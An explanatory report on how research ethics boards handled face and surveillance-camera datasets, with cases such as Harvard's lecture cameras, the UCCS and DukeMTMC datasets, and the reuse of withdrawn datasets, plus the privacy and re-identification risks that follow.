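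Review offices have begun to give their own advice, and at least one holds that data about people are still about those people when researchers use them to study an algorithm. Kacey Pratt, then interim director of the office that runs the review boards at the University of California San Diego, presented a set of worked examples in January 2025, titled *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research*. Pratt (2025) asks first whether the information is about a living individual, and then how the researcher got it. A survey of farm workers about the farm's use of antibiotics is a doubtful case, since the answers may concern the farm rather than the workers. When researchers train an algorithm to detect bias on a de-identified dataset, Pratt considers the data "about the individuals". That project still falls outside the rule because it involves no interaction, no intervention and no identifiable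 private information.

Under San Diego's approach, the developer of a face dataset could not rely on having studied only software, and would have to show that the faces were not private or not identifiable. Removing names is a familiar way to make a spreadsheet non-identifiable, but people in a folder of portraits could still be recognized by their faces.

Chuan Huang, a radiology researcher who has reviewed for Emory University's ethics board since 2016, proposes a different test in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (2026). Huang asks whether a problem with the AI affects participants and could change what the board requires. If a fixed program outlines tumours on old brain scans and nobody uses the results in treatment, Huang considers its mistakes a scientific matter. A board should worry more if a trained model could reveal information about an individual participant, and Huang suggests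 expert review when researchers plan to distribute such a model. Huang is giving a personal view rather than Emory policy, and is writing about hospital data, not pictures of the public.

That question is useful for face recognition, where the finished system may store a gallery of faces so that it can identify those people. But the question helps only people whom the office already regards as participants, and someone in a downloaded street photograph would first have to meet the definition.

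Other guidance is less detailed. Teachers College, Columbia University's school of education, repeats SACHRP's "about whom" question in its guidance for researchers, refers them to a guide on identifiers, and adds that reviewers may ask for a technology's privacy statement. A group of institutions formed the *Big Data IRB Collaborative* with PRIM&R, a professional association for research ethics, because they saw a gap in the guidance. The documents it lists include a worksheet for deciding whether reusing data in AI work involves human subjects.

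### How dataset builders treat the people

People who assemble image datasets seldom treat those pictured as participants, whatever ethics offices decide. Scheuerman and colleagues read the papers and websites behind the 125 datasets they studied, looking for points where a person could learn of the collection or object to it. Ordinary people, rather than celebrities or public figures, appear in 101 of them. Only one, filmed by drones, had no recognisable human faces.

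Two of the 125 datasets mention consent. For one, its makers got permission from 50 Facebook users, though it is unclear whether the friends who also appear in the images agreed. The other's makers asked the photographs' copyright holders, who may not be the people in them. Three datasets offer a way to have an image removed, and in two of those the offer is to copyright owners.

Terms of use protect the builders of datasets more often than the people shown. Sixteen datasets have terms protecting their builders from legal liability, and 48 forbid commercial use, but only three forbid uses that would violate ethics or privacy. Anyone who wants the WhoIsIt face database must agree that it is "valuable intellectual property". The builders of several collections did consider the people shown, and argued that those people had uploaded their pictures voluntarily. According to one team, people who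 posted their photographs on Hot-or-Not, a site where strangers rate each other's looks, "waive their privacy expectations".

These figures have two limitations. Scheuerman and colleagues chose some datasets because they were famous or controversial, although they picked 88 of the 125 at random from a larger list. They also relied on what the builders wrote down, so a team that asked permission but never mentioned it would be counted as not having asked. That is unlikely to explain all 123 datasets that don't mention permission, particularly those built from pictures taken from the web in bulk.

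The Common Rule's definition of a human subject helps explain why review did not stop the decline in consent that Raji and Fried found in their survey of face datasets. Volunteers who sit for photographs are human subjects because the researcher interacts with them. People whose faces come from the web are not human subjects unless the images are private, even if the faces and the purpose are the same. Collecting images from the web is cheaper and also receives less oversight.

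### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

Researchers now rarely need to make this argument explicitly. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with each paper. In one item, they report whether the paper describes the risks to study participants, and whether the researchers disclosed those risks and obtained approval from an IRB or its local equivalent. Authors may answer "N/A", meaning that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects.

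Huang and colleagues, whose software finds people in crowds, answered "N/A" and gave "N/A" as the justification. So did Rawlekar and colleagues, whose software divides celebrities' faces into parts.

Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) also answered "N/A" in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, which tests benchmarks where software must find a picture from another picture and a written change to it. They gave three reasons: public benchmark data, minimal risk and the absence of any formal IRB process. But their answer concerns the annotators who checked 4,741 of the test queries, not anyone in the photographs. Kaushik and colleagues wrote about annotators of this kind, and by their reasoning the answer is right, since the annotators were judging the queries and not supplying facts about themselves.

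All three answers comply with the conference's rules. The NeurIPS (2026) code of ethics tells authors to follow their institution's process if the research involves "direct interactions" between people and either the researchers or a technical system. Running a program over downloaded photographs involves neither. The checklist also defers to the requirements of the authors' own country or institution. Most of the *BiHashFormer* team works at Tsinghua, where the Common Rule would not normally apply. The Illinois researchers behind the work on faces are at an American university, but they can say that published celebrity photographs are not private information.

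An author can therefore write "N/A" without deciding whether the pictures are about the people in them, and readers can't tell from a bare "N/A" whether anyone considered the question. Three papers are too few to show how common this is. The nearest count comes from language research, where Kaushik and colleagues cite a finding that 14 of 703 papers using crowdworkers between 2015 and 2020 mentioned IRB review or exemption. Those papers involved people the researchers had hired.

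A separate part of the NeurIPS code covers the people in datasets. Authors who create a dataset with "real data of real people" should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. This duty is broader than the Common Rule's because it doesn't depend on privacy or interaction. A team that releases new street footage could answer "N/A" about IRB approval and still have to explain why it could not ask for consent. The duty applies only to those who create a dataset. Authors who reuse one must respect its licence, limit the exposure of personal information and avoid collections that their makers have withdrawn, but the code does not require them to find out whether anyone in the pictures consented.

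## Which camera and photo projects were cleared, and on what grounds?

Newspapers tend to report that an ethics board "approved" a project, whatever the board decided. When Harvard's lecture-hall cameras became news in November 2014, The Harvard Crimson wrote that the university's review board had approved the study, but also that board members had said the work "did not constitute human subjects research". These statements conflict, because a board that finds no human subjects has nothing to approve. Approval, unlike an exemption, involves weighing the risks and commits the researchers to a protocol, the written plan of what they will record and who will see it.

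Seven American projects are documented well enough to sort by what the review office did. The sample is skewed. Most of the projects became controversial because a professor, a parent or a journalist objected, and the NIST papers are easy to find because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, posted them. Camera studies that nobody complained about are missing. The seven are therefore good evidence of the reasons universities and agencies give, but not of how often they give each one.

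### Not human subjects research: Harvard and NIST

In the spring of 2014, researchers at the Harvard Initiative for Learning and Teaching put GoPro cameras at the front of four lecture halls and took a picture every minute during all the courses that met there. The cameras were in plain view, according to the study's slides, *Lecture attendance research* (2014), and the halls already had equipment for recording lectures.

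Delwiche (2014), in *Controversial Study Photographed 29 Courses in Total*, reported the number of courses photographed after pressing the researchers for it. The researchers did not say how many students the 29 courses had. They had presented results for 10 of them, which had about 2,000 students in total. Press reports, including The Christian Science Monitor's *Faculty and students troubled as Harvard secretly photographs undergrads*, confused courses with lecture halls and put the number of people photographed at about 2,000 undergraduates in 10 halls.

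The initiative ran the study itself, under Peter Bol, Harvard's vice provost for advances in learning. A $40 million gift had created the initiative, according to Harvard Magazine's *More disclosures of surveillance in Harvard classrooms* (2014). Bol had heard colleagues complain that students were skipping lectures, and found that nobody had the data to check. The researchers spent seven months developing software that told occupied seats from empty ones, largely by colour. They also looked at the pictures themselves, which descriptions of the study as automated counting leave out. They counted a random sample of images by hand to test the software (the two counts had a correlation of 0.99), and went back to the pictures when a result looked odd.

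In *Notes from the Vice Provost*, Bol told the faculty that the plan had gone to Harvard's IRB, the Committee on the Use of Human Subjects in Research. The IRB concluded that the study was not human subjects research, so it never went to the full committee. The Common Rule therefore did not require anyone to tell the students about the cameras beforehand, and nobody told them or their lecturers.

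Bol reported the committee's conclusion but not its reasons. Campus Technology's *Harvard Researchers Under Fire for Snapping Student Pix without Letting Them Know* (2014) cited a university web page whose test was whether the information is "strictly factual" and whether the research sets out to study the people involved. Harvard's study fits that test poorly because it studied how students behave. The slides compare attendance by weekday, point in the semester and whether a course counted as a premedical requirement. "People vote with their feet," said Samuel Moulton, who helped lead the work, in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard faculty object to cameras monitoring attendance*.

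The ruling was defensible, though not for the reason the press gave. A better ground is that the researchers had no names. They didn't know who was enrolled, the software recorded only whether each seat was full, and Bol ordered the images destroyed once he had the counts. Until then, the files held months of pictures of students in class. A lecturer could probably have named some of them, but the rule concerns what the investigator could readily find out. Whether the pictures were private is less clear than it would be for pictures taken on a pavement, because a lecture hall is open mainly to people taking the course. Still, a student there expects the lecturer to see her, and she may well expect to be recorded if the hall has video equipment.

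The study found that average lecture attendance was 60%, falling from 79% at the start of the semester to 43% at the end. From August, Bol showed lecturers the figures for their own courses and offered to delete them. All the lecturers he had met by November agreed to let the figures be used. The students were not given this choice, and learned of the pictures only after Harry Lewis, a computer scientist and former dean of Harvard College, raised the matter at a faculty meeting, having heard about it from two untenured colleagues. Bol then wrote to the students in all 29 courses, assuring them that the study had captured images "only of the physical classroom seats", although he had told the faculty a week earlier that the camera took pictures of the audience.

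Some professors were angry, and one called the study "Orwellian". Two others told The Crimson they did not consider it spying. Harvard's president, Drew Faust, referred the study to a committee on electronic privacy, whose memorandum appears in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard measures on classroom privacy* (2015). The committee decided that the university's policy on electronic information did not apply, because the researchers had not opened any student's files or accounts. It added that some advance notice seemed desirable in classroom studies, except where notice would ruin a vitally important study. Two Harvard committees had now decided that their own rules did not cover the study. Harvard has since changed its procedures for research on students.

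NIST, the federal standards agency, reached the same finding on different grounds for its project testing software that matches tattoos. The FBI had taken the pictures for its own purposes, not for research, and they showed what NIST's form calls "encountered subjects". These people were not passers-by, so NIST could hardly have relied on their being in public. NIST did the work itself as part of its standards mission, and the FBI supplied the images under an agreement signed in April 2014.

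Romine (2015), in *Determination for ITL Project# ITL-0002*, found in April 2015 that the research involved no human subjects because NIST had only coded data. Each picture came with a number standing for a person, and the FBI kept the key linking numbers to names. Under OHRP's guidance, which NIST follows, coded information can count as non-identifiable if the researchers cannot access the key. NIST also argued on its form that tattoos are not well suited to identifying an individual, and that investigators use them to narrow down a pool of possible people. That is true but leaves out that police collect tattoo pictures because they help identify people, and that a code does not disguise a tattoo of somebody's name.

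Six months later, NIST had to make the coding argument about faces, where it is harder to make. The Michigan State Police project covered images of faces as well as tattoos, along with each person's year of birth, gender and race. Again the police kept the key. The papers attached to Romine's October memorandum give the laboratory's conditions as a further reason why nobody could readily learn who the people were. Staff kept the images behind locked doors on a private network without internet access, and could not take them out. Everyone who used the laboratory signed an undertaking not to try to identify anyone. A user who recognised a face was to keep the name secret and tell a supervisor only that it had happened. On this approach, a picture of a face can be non-identifiable because of the conditions in which a researcher looks at it. This is a serious argument, but it does not help a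 researcher who wants to publish the pictures.

The April ruling is awkward because the team asked for it after doing the research. Romine wrote that nobody had known this use of data needed a ruling. He looked at the manuscript and supporting papers and concluded that the answer would have been the same beforehand, so the finished work could stand. He told staff to ask first in future. Romine also directed the laboratory that had done the research. He was not one of the investigators, but a finding that the work involved human subjects would have left his laboratory with a completed study that no board had reviewed. For the Michigan project, the agency's human subjects office made the decision before the work began.

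### Exempt: Colorado Springs

Boult's hidden-camera project is the only one of the seven with an exemption on record. According to UCCS, the camera took one frame per second through an 800 mm lens on 20 days between February 2012 and September 2013. The team labelled 1,732 people and had pictures of about a fifth of them from two or more days. The people labelled included faculty members and others as well as students, according to Denver7's *CU Colorado Springs students secretly photographed for government-backed facial-recognition research*.

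*Smile, You're In a Facial Recognition Study* (Today's General Counsel, 2019) lists among the funders the Navy's research office, the military's Special Operations Command and the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The Navy wanted a way to spot threats to its ports, bases and ships, Schmidt reported, and it bought the analysis of the results in 2013. UCCS says that none of the agencies explicitly asked for the dataset and that, according to its records, no US government agency has ever downloaded it.

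The campus board classified the collection as exempt under the number 07-084. Boult's laboratory filed the application when it first sought funding for the work. Schmidt dates the research from 2007, and the application number suggests the same year, so the exemption may be about five years older than the first photograph. An exemption covers only the study that the researcher described. If the original filing mentioned a telephoto lens trained on students who didn't know about it, the exemption covered the photography, but if it described face recognition research in general terms, the laboratory should have gone back to the board. UCCS's explanation does not make clear which description the filing gave.

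UCCS's reasons were the public place and the lack of interaction. Boult gave Schmidt another, that "we were not identifying people". This reason fits the conditions of the exemption better than the other two, since the laboratory had numbers but no names.

Boult said the main privacy risk was that someone might recognise a face in the dataset and learn where that person could be found. The laboratory tried to reduce this risk by holding the pictures back until the students had graduated, but accounts differ on how long it waited. Schmidt gives four years from the end of the study in 2013. KUNC's *Study On Colorado Springs Campus Took Secret Pictures* reports that Boult waited five, while Denver7 reports that the data was available for download from 2016. If 2016 is right, a first-year student who walked past in September 2013 could still have been on campus when the pictures came out. Many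 of the staff could still have been there on any of these dates.

Press accounts of the decision are confused. Schmidt wrote that the board had approved the research after weighing its risks against its benefits to society, and KRDO's *UCCS professor defends facial recognition project that photographed unsuspecting students* also reports that the university approved it. The board may have done more than an exemption requires, but it seems likelier that Boult or the newspaper described an exemption in terms used for ordinary review.

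Boult told KRDO that four or five other universities had done the same kind of research. The University of Maryland, part of the same research effort, used a similar method but got permission from the people it recorded. Boult also worked with consenting subjects for a small part of his own research. Consent was evidently practical for some of this work, despite Boult's argument for hiding the camera.

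The university never found fault with the project. The laboratory took the dataset down in April 2019, after an outside analysis drew attention to the information stored in the image files. UCCS says it did so because this information could narrow the search for a match, making the dataset unsuitable for competitions, though Boult told Schmidt that leaving in the location data also violated privacy. He offered to delete the pictures of anyone who asked. Because the laboratory had no names, anyone who wanted to be removed would have to send in a photograph, which UCCS acknowledges is ironic. Researchers have since used the Colorado Springs pictures again.

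### No ruling on record: Stanford and Wilmington

Two other teams took their images from the internet, and neither appears to have had a formal decision from a board.

The owners of BrainWash, a café and laundromat in San Francisco, had a camera in a corner of the room that streamed live video to the internet through Angelcam. Stanford researchers Russell Stewart, Mykhaylo Andriluka and Andrew Ng used footage from the stream in a 2015 paper on software that picks out people in crowded scenes. The footage shows customers milling about or ordering coffee. The software finds heads but does not recognise anyone, and most of the faces are blurred, according to The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020). The article does not mention a funder.

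The paper does not mention any notice to the customers. Stanford's board declined to comment on the project in 2020, but a university spokesperson, E.J. Miranda, explained that the café's owners had installed the camera and the researchers had only used what it showed. The board requires informed consent in many cases, Miranda wrote, "but not where existing images are used from the public domain in this context". Studies of this sort "might" need approval from the privacy office, the research compliance office that runs the IRB, and two others. Miranda did not confirm that any of them had reviewed this one.

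That is a reason for not asking the customers' permission, but it leaves open whether anyone reviewed the study, since a board can review a project and still waive consent. It is also a questionable description of what happened. The exemption then in force covered "existing data" from publicly available sources, which suits old photographs, but a live stream has no past images to collect. The researchers had to choose when to record, much as they would have with their own camera, although they could not control where the streaming camera pointed.

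Stanford had a stronger argument under the definition of a human subject. The team had no contact with the customers, and people in a café expect others to see them. Whether they could expect not to be recorded depends partly on whether they knew about the camera, and Stanford declined to comment on that.

Miranda's account implies that the same team would have faced closer scrutiny if it had put up its own camera, even though the customers' position would have been identical. A researcher who wants to avoid questions therefore has some reason to look for a business that is already filming. Stanford's privacy standards call for clear notice before anyone collects personal data, but the university describes them as best practices that it may not follow in every case.

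In 2019, about a month after the Financial Times mentioned the dataset, Stanford removed it from its online archive "at the request of the depositor". Researchers in several countries had already used it.

Karl Ricanek, a face recognition researcher at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, led a team that built a dataset of more than a million still frames from YouTube videos that 38 transgender people had made of themselves to document their medical transitions. The team wanted to train software to recognise people before and after hormone therapy. Ricanek justified the work by saying that a terrorist might use hormones to get past face recognition at a border, though there is no known example of this. Vice's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years*, the fullest news account, does not name a funder.

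Ricanek said the university's board told him that he didn't need its approval. The board told the researcher Os Keyes by email that it did not require an application because the images came from "a public social media website". The university told Vice that Ricanek had not formally sought approval in 2012 and might have asked informally, by phone or in person. It added that publicly available data would not count as private information under the federal rules. These explanations all came years later, whereas Harvard's researchers could point to a protocol they had submitted and an answer they had received.

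Wilmington's position is sound as a reading of the Common Rule. Anyone could watch the videos, so they were probably not private, and an office that accepts this does not have to consider that they showed full faces and could be traced directly to a named account. But the frames record changes in people's bodies during medical treatment. If the same pictures had come from a clinic's files, they would have been close to the regulation's example of private information. One person in the videos told Ricanek that the dataset was her "biggest nightmare", and those he spoke to worried about pictures from before their transition becoming public. He told Vice that he hadn't thought of that at the time. A board might not have thought of it either, but an application would have put the project before someone whose job was to ask about such risks.

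Accounts differ on whether the 38 people knew they were in the dataset. Ricanek said that he wrote to everyone whose contact details he could find, and that nobody refused. Keyes and Jeanie Austin, who audited the project using documents from a public records request, found no such messages, but they did find an email in which a postdoctoral researcher on the team told a third party that the participants had not consented. Ricanek said the university lost old emails when it changed computer systems, and Vice allows that the records may be incomplete. But Chase Ross, one of the people in the dataset, was shocked to learn of it from Vice's reporter, and another had complained to Ricanek in 2017 that nobody had ever contacted her. The evidence suggests that Ricanek did not reach everyone, and there is little evidence that he reached many.

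After the 2017 complaint, Ricanek promised to stop sharing the dataset. Keyes and Austin later found that a copy with the full videos had remained in his laboratory's online storage until 2021.

### Approved: Duke and the University of Washington

An ethics board at Duke approved a study plan, but the researchers departed from it. On one day in March 2014, a team led by the computer scientist Carlo Tomasi recorded 85 minutes of video from each of eight campus cameras, timed for when students would be moving between classes. The footage contained more than two million frames and showed about 2,000 people. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the study, which was meant to improve software that follows many people from one camera to the next. The team named the dataset DukeMTMC, for multi-target, multi-camera tracking.

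The board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space", with the data given only to people who requested access, according to Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces*. The researchers instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website, which Schoenfeld called a "significant deviation from the approved protocol". He did not explain why the board set those terms, or say whether the full board or a single reviewer had approved them.

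The Duke project is the only one of the seven in which a university is on record as finding that its researchers had broken the rules, partly because the other filming projects had few conditions to break. Had the Duke team proposed from the start to film people on open campus paths, another university's office might well have decided that the project involved no human subjects, and the outdoor filming would have been within the rules. The filming was a breach because it went against the team's commitment to the board, and the public setting did not excuse it.

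People at Duke had some warning. Ergys Ristani, one of the researchers, told the Financial Times that the team had put up posters around the area and that nobody asked to be left out. Harvard and Colorado Springs offered less. The Chronicle doubts that every passer-by saw the posters or understood them, and students could stay out of the dataset only by changing their route or finding someone to ask.

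The board did not investigate the study it had approved until after press reports in 2019, five years after the filming. The team had described the data openly in a paper in September 2016. Duke took the website down on 25 April 2019, by which time groups in several countries had copies. Tomasi apologised to those he had recorded and took full responsibility. He also wrote that he had never worked on face recognition, and that the aim was to analyse the motion of objects, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other". This is the familiar argument that the people in a dataset are only examples. It may describe his research fairly, but it has no bearing on whether he followed the protocol.

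The University of Washington study never recorded any video. Researchers led by Gail Joseph, who works on early childhood education, planned to have preschool teachers wear small cameras that would film roughly what the teacher saw, including the children. They might also have set up a stationary camera in the room. They would have filmed for up to 150 minutes a morning, on up to four visits in a month. Staff would have scored the videos for the quality of teaching, and the team would have used the scores to train AI models to do the same. Faith Boninger of the National Education Policy Center said the excerpts she had seen left questions unanswered, including who was paying for the study.

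The University of Washington's *Parent/Guardian Permission Form*, sent home to families, stated that all activities complied with the university IRB's approval. It did not explain what kind of review the board had done or why the board approved the project. A preschool classroom is not a public place, and the form treated the videos as identifiable, so the researchers could not have relied on most of the arguments used in the other cases and had to ask the parents for permission.

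The main dispute became how the researchers approached parents. Joseph Cox broke the story in 404 Media's *Researchers Wanted Preschool Teachers to Wear Cameras to Train AI* (2026). His first version, published on 18 May, called the programme opt-out, meaning that parents had to act to keep their children out of the recordings. PetaPixel's *Plan For Teachers to Record Children For AI Training Purposes Scrapped* (2026) repeated this. The 404 Media article, since revised, attributes the opt-out description to one parent's understanding and reports the university's position that a classroom could take part only with permission for all of its children.

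The form is unclear about whether parents had to opt in or opt out. It opens with a request for permission, but later includes the statement that parents "may decline or withdraw" at any time. The university's statements don't quite agree either. Jackson Holtz, a University of Washington spokesman, told 404 Media that if even one family opted out, the whole classroom would be excluded. Under that rule, a class would stay in the study if a family never answered, whereas a rule requiring every family's permission would exclude it. The parent also reported hearing from school staff that the researchers would put stickers on children whose families had opted out, which would make little sense if their whole class were excluded. The evidence doesn't establish that the study was simply opt-out, but parents had good reason to be confused.

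Parents also complained that the uses of the videos were "not limited to" those listed on the form. The team might share clips in a restricted research dataset and show images at conferences, blurring children's faces "whenever possible". Parents could have recordings deleted, but perhaps not once the team had used them to train a model. One mother said that the forms came only in English and that many families at the school were migrants whose first language was not English.

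Holtz described the mailing as early outreach to find out how families would feel about the project. The first responses from parents led the university to end the study at every site, and it began telling the preschools. The university did not mention the board reviewing the study again. It also removed the study's description from its website after 404 Media contacted it.

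## What happens to the images, and can the people in them be identified?

Duke shut its dataset's website in April 2019, after the footage had been open to anyone for more than two years. Nobody had to give a name to download it, so the university had no list of people to contact. Most of what is known about the footage since then comes from outsiders who searched the research literature and counted its uses.

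### Who used the Duke footage

Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, collected papers that cited the dataset, checked that each had used it, and located each by its authors' institutions. More than twice as many citations came from China as from the United States, and in 2018 alone over 90 projects in China acknowledged using the footage. Harvey gives no full table by country, and the stated total of "over 100" papers seems low given those figures.

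The Chinese users included the surveillance and face recognition companies CloudWalk, Hikvision, Megvii, SenseNets and SenseTime, as well as the National University of Defense Technology and the army's engineering university. In 2018 researchers at SenseNets and SenseTime used the images of the Duke students to test a system that they said could help track suspects. Harvey cites reports linking both companies to the surveillance of Uighur Muslims.

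Harvey points out that American and European groups also used the footage, for the same technical reasons. Microsoft and IBM researchers published work using it, and the US Department of Homeland Security and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, carried out or supported other projects. One paper had authors from both University College London and the National University of Defense Technology. The ratio between countries therefore probably reflects where people do this kind of research more than who would misuse it.

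Carlo Tomasi's team did not work on face recognition, but other researchers used its footage for that purpose. Researchers also turned the footage into new datasets for matching people between cameras, studying groups and labelling people's attributes. Some of the students it filmed also appear in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset of low-resolution faces for testing face recognition. SeeQuestor, a company that supplies video analysis to police forces including Scotland Yard, partly funded QMUL-SurvFace.

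### Why taking it down changed little

In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan identified at least 135 papers that used the Duke data and came out after its withdrawal, which they date to June 2019. Many appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences. At least 116 of the 135 used a derived dataset, made by cropping, relabelling or merging the original.

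Some of those 135 papers must have been under way before the withdrawal. A group that had finished its experiments in March 2019 could reasonably have published in the autumn. But publication delays can't explain why DukeMTMC-ReID, the most popular derived set, was still free to download when Peng and colleagues wrote. The count of 135 also leaves out anyone who used the pictures without publishing, including companies.

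The licence is part of the reason. Duke's team had released the footage on terms that let anyone share and adapt it for non-commercial purposes with credit, so people who made and posted derived sets could say they had permission. Tomasi's team could take down its own website but not those sets. Research practice also matters, because researchers show that a new method is better by running it on the same pictures as the old ones, and a group that drops a popular benchmark can't make that comparison.

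Duke's approved plan limited the data to people who asked for it. Following it would have helped with one of these problems, because the team could have contacted those people about the withdrawal instead of only changing a web page. Recipients could still have passed on copies.

Duke's case is not unusual. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity faces, in 2019, but Peng and colleagues found the original on a file-sharing network and several derived versions that anyone could download. They also traced at least 14 sets derived from Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection of news photographs, and seven of these were freely available. In one, somebody had drawn masks on the faces after the Covid-19 pandemic began, a use no review board would have thought to ask about when the original came out in 2007.

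### The Colorado Springs pictures return

UCCS suspended its dataset in 2019 but planned a new version, which Kasım and colleagues, including Boult, used in a 2024 competition they organised. The new version has more than 85,000 labelled faces, up from about 70,000 in 2017. The organisers put 1,000 of the people on a "watchlist", cut out ten pictures of each, and asked entrants to find these people in the remaining photographs while ignoring everyone else.

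Four teams entered, including the German company DERMALOG, and one co-author works for Brazil's federal police. The organisers had re-encoded the images to remove the metadata showing when and how they were taken, which critics had objected to in 2019. They wrote that "IRB approval" covered the collection, though the campus board had exempted it. They also described the place as the university's private premises. The university may own the lawn, but that description is hard to reconcile with its defence of the exemption, which was that the students were in public.

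The system that best recognised the students at the competition's most lenient setting had been trained on a version of MS-Celeb-1M, a withdrawn set of celebrity pictures. The students' pictures had also once been withdrawn, but nobody broke a rule by using either set.

### From papers to patents

Research papers show only the users who publish. To find evidence of commercial interest, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, linked papers published from 1990 to 2020 at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, to the patents that cite them. *Nature* published the study in 2025, and its press release, reproduced in Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), says the study covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. The team closely read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents, and judged that 90% of the papers and 86% of the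 patents extracted data about people.

The preprint's main finding is that the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The number of papers cited by any patent grew from 664 to 2,327, about three and a half times, and the share of those papers cited by surveillance patents grew from 50% to 79%. So most of the increase comes from growth in patented research of every kind, although the shift towards surveillance also contributed.

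The findings depend heavily on how the team defined a surveillance patent. They counted any patent containing at least one word from a list of terms that indicate an interest in human bodies, body parts, places where people live and work, or other traces of people. They checked each word by reading ten patents that used it and dropped ambiguous words such as "store". This is a reasonable way to sort 23,000 documents, but the definition is broad enough that a patent on stopping a car before it hits a pedestrian could well qualify.

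A citation shows that someone involved in the patent knew of the paper and thought it relevant. It doesn't show that anyone built or sold the invention or used the pictures behind the paper, so a Duke student couldn't learn from the study where her image went. The study may also undercount links between the research and surveillance. The paper-patent links it used were over 99% accurate in manual checks but included only 78% of the true ones, and some surveillance work is never submitted for a patent.

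The study's evidence about language is stronger. One paper in the sample says it will use the word "objects" for both things and human body parts, and a patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". Another paper never mentions people in its text, but the tiny print in its first figure lists "person", "people" and "person sitting" among the objects it classifies. Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, said it had become normal to use "object" as an umbrella term, often synonymous with "people", according to The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025).

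Kalluri and colleagues call this obfuscation. Another explanation is that many of these methods work on anything with an outline, and "object detection" is just the name of the task. Either way, the effect on review may be the same, because an administrator who reads an application about tracking multiple objects has no particular reason to ask whether the objects are students.

### How well software recognises the Colorado students

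Published accuracy figures for the Colorado pictures range from under 3% to 92%, mostly because testers measured different things.

In the simplest kind of test, called closed-set, the software must always pick someone from its list, and the score counts only people who are on it. Günther and colleagues reported that the best entrant in the 2017 competition got almost 90% of the faces right on that measure. But when the same system was run on everyone in the pictures, it also made more than 30,000 false identifications, matching strangers, and occasionally patches of background, to people on the list.

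An open-set test counts those errors. The software scores each match, and the tester sets a threshold below which it must label the face "unknown". Raising the threshold reduces both false identifications and correct ones. With the threshold set to allow 1,000 false identifications, the best two systems of 2017 recognised about half of the known faces. When the pictures of a person came from different days, every system recognised less than 20% with 1,000 false identifications allowed, and less than 3% with only 100 allowed.

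In 2024 the organisers measured false identifications per photograph, using 20,534 test photographs and 31,512 faces of people on the watchlist. The last two columns below are calculated from their results by multiplication.

| False identifications allowed | Best system's share of watchlist faces recognised | Wrong matches in total | Correct matches in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per photograph | 92% | about 20,500 | about 29,000 |
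| 1 per 10 photographs | 75% | about 2,050 | about 23,500 |
| 1 per 100 photographs | 37% | about 205 | about 11,800 |
| 1 per 1,000 photographs | 16% | about 20 | about 5,200 |

In the 2017 competition, 1,000 errors came to about one for every 15 known faces. The second row of the table shows the same proportion for 2024. Accuracy at that error rate rose from about a half to three quarters in seven years. This comparison is rough because the 2024 organisers had corrected many wrong labels, which raises scores, and had used fewer pictures from the same day, which makes the test harder.

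The bottom row deserves more attention than the top one. A 16% rate would be too low for an airport gate, but it would give someone searching a dataset about 5,200 correct matches and about 20 wrong ones. The people on the watchlist appear in the test photographs about 32 times each on average, and a searcher needs only one of those appearances to match. The chance of finding a person can therefore be much higher than the chance of matching any one face. This doesn't mean that nearly everyone can be found, since many people will have only bad pictures.

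None of these tests identifies anyone by name. The software starts with ten pictures of a person from the same camera and finds more pictures of that person. Starting with a single portrait from a social media page would be harder, but these figures don't measure by how much.

### What the time of day gives away

The 2016 release of the Colorado pictures included the date and time of each photograph, stored in the file but not visible in the image. *UnConstrained College Students Dataset* lists how many pictures the camera took on each day. Over 7,000 were taken on Tuesdays around noon, and none on a Friday or a weekend. The researchers had timed the camera to catch people between classes, so the pictures were in effect a record of students' timetables.

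How much could that reveal? Suppose that an unnamed woman walks past at 12:25 on Monday 28 January 2013 and again on Wednesday 13 and Wednesday 20 February, all days on which the camera was running. The following numbers are invented, but not wildly so:

- The campus has 10,000 students, and 900 of them have a class at 12:30 on Mondays and Wednesdays.
- A third of those classes are in the buildings she is walking towards, which leaves 300 students.
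- She also passes on Tuesdays, just before a class that 400 students take. If Tuesday choices have nothing to do with Monday ones, 300 × 400 ÷ 10,000 = 12 students fit both.
- Half of the 12 are women, so six candidates remain.

The third step is the weakest. Students on the same degree take the same classes, so the true overlap might be 50 rather than 12. She might also be going to lunch rather than to a class. The calculation also needs enrolment lists, which a lecturer or an administrator could get but a stranger usually couldn't.

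But face recognition becomes much more dangerous when a searcher can narrow the list of candidates even roughly, as the timetable allows. Suppose a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in every 1,000. Comparing her picture with portraits of all 10,000 students would produce about ten false matches, and the searcher couldn't tell which candidate was right. Comparing it with only six portraits would almost never produce any.

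Someone who already has a student's photograph, such as a former boyfriend, can also search the dataset for her face and learn when she walks past the library, without needing an enrolment list. By the time the dataset was released, these times were probably out of date for most students, though less so for staff.

Removing the times from the 2024 version was sensible, but it doesn't change the copies that people downloaded between 2016 and 2019. The pictures themselves also still contain clues to when they were taken. The Colorado photographs show snow, rain and strong shadows, and anyone can look up old weather. Harvey did something like this with the Duke footage, reading 14 March 2014 from its timestamps and then checking the weather in Durham, which supported that date but didn't prove it.

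### What blurring a face removes

Blurring faces is the usual safeguard against identification, but the software must first find the face. In *Face Detection on Surveillance Images*, Nouyed and Guo (2019) tested nine face detectors on 11,110 labelled faces from Colorado Springs. The best three found between 87% and 97% of them. Three others found fewer than 1%, because they were designed for clearer pictures. The detector with the highest score also produced almost 877,000 false alarms.

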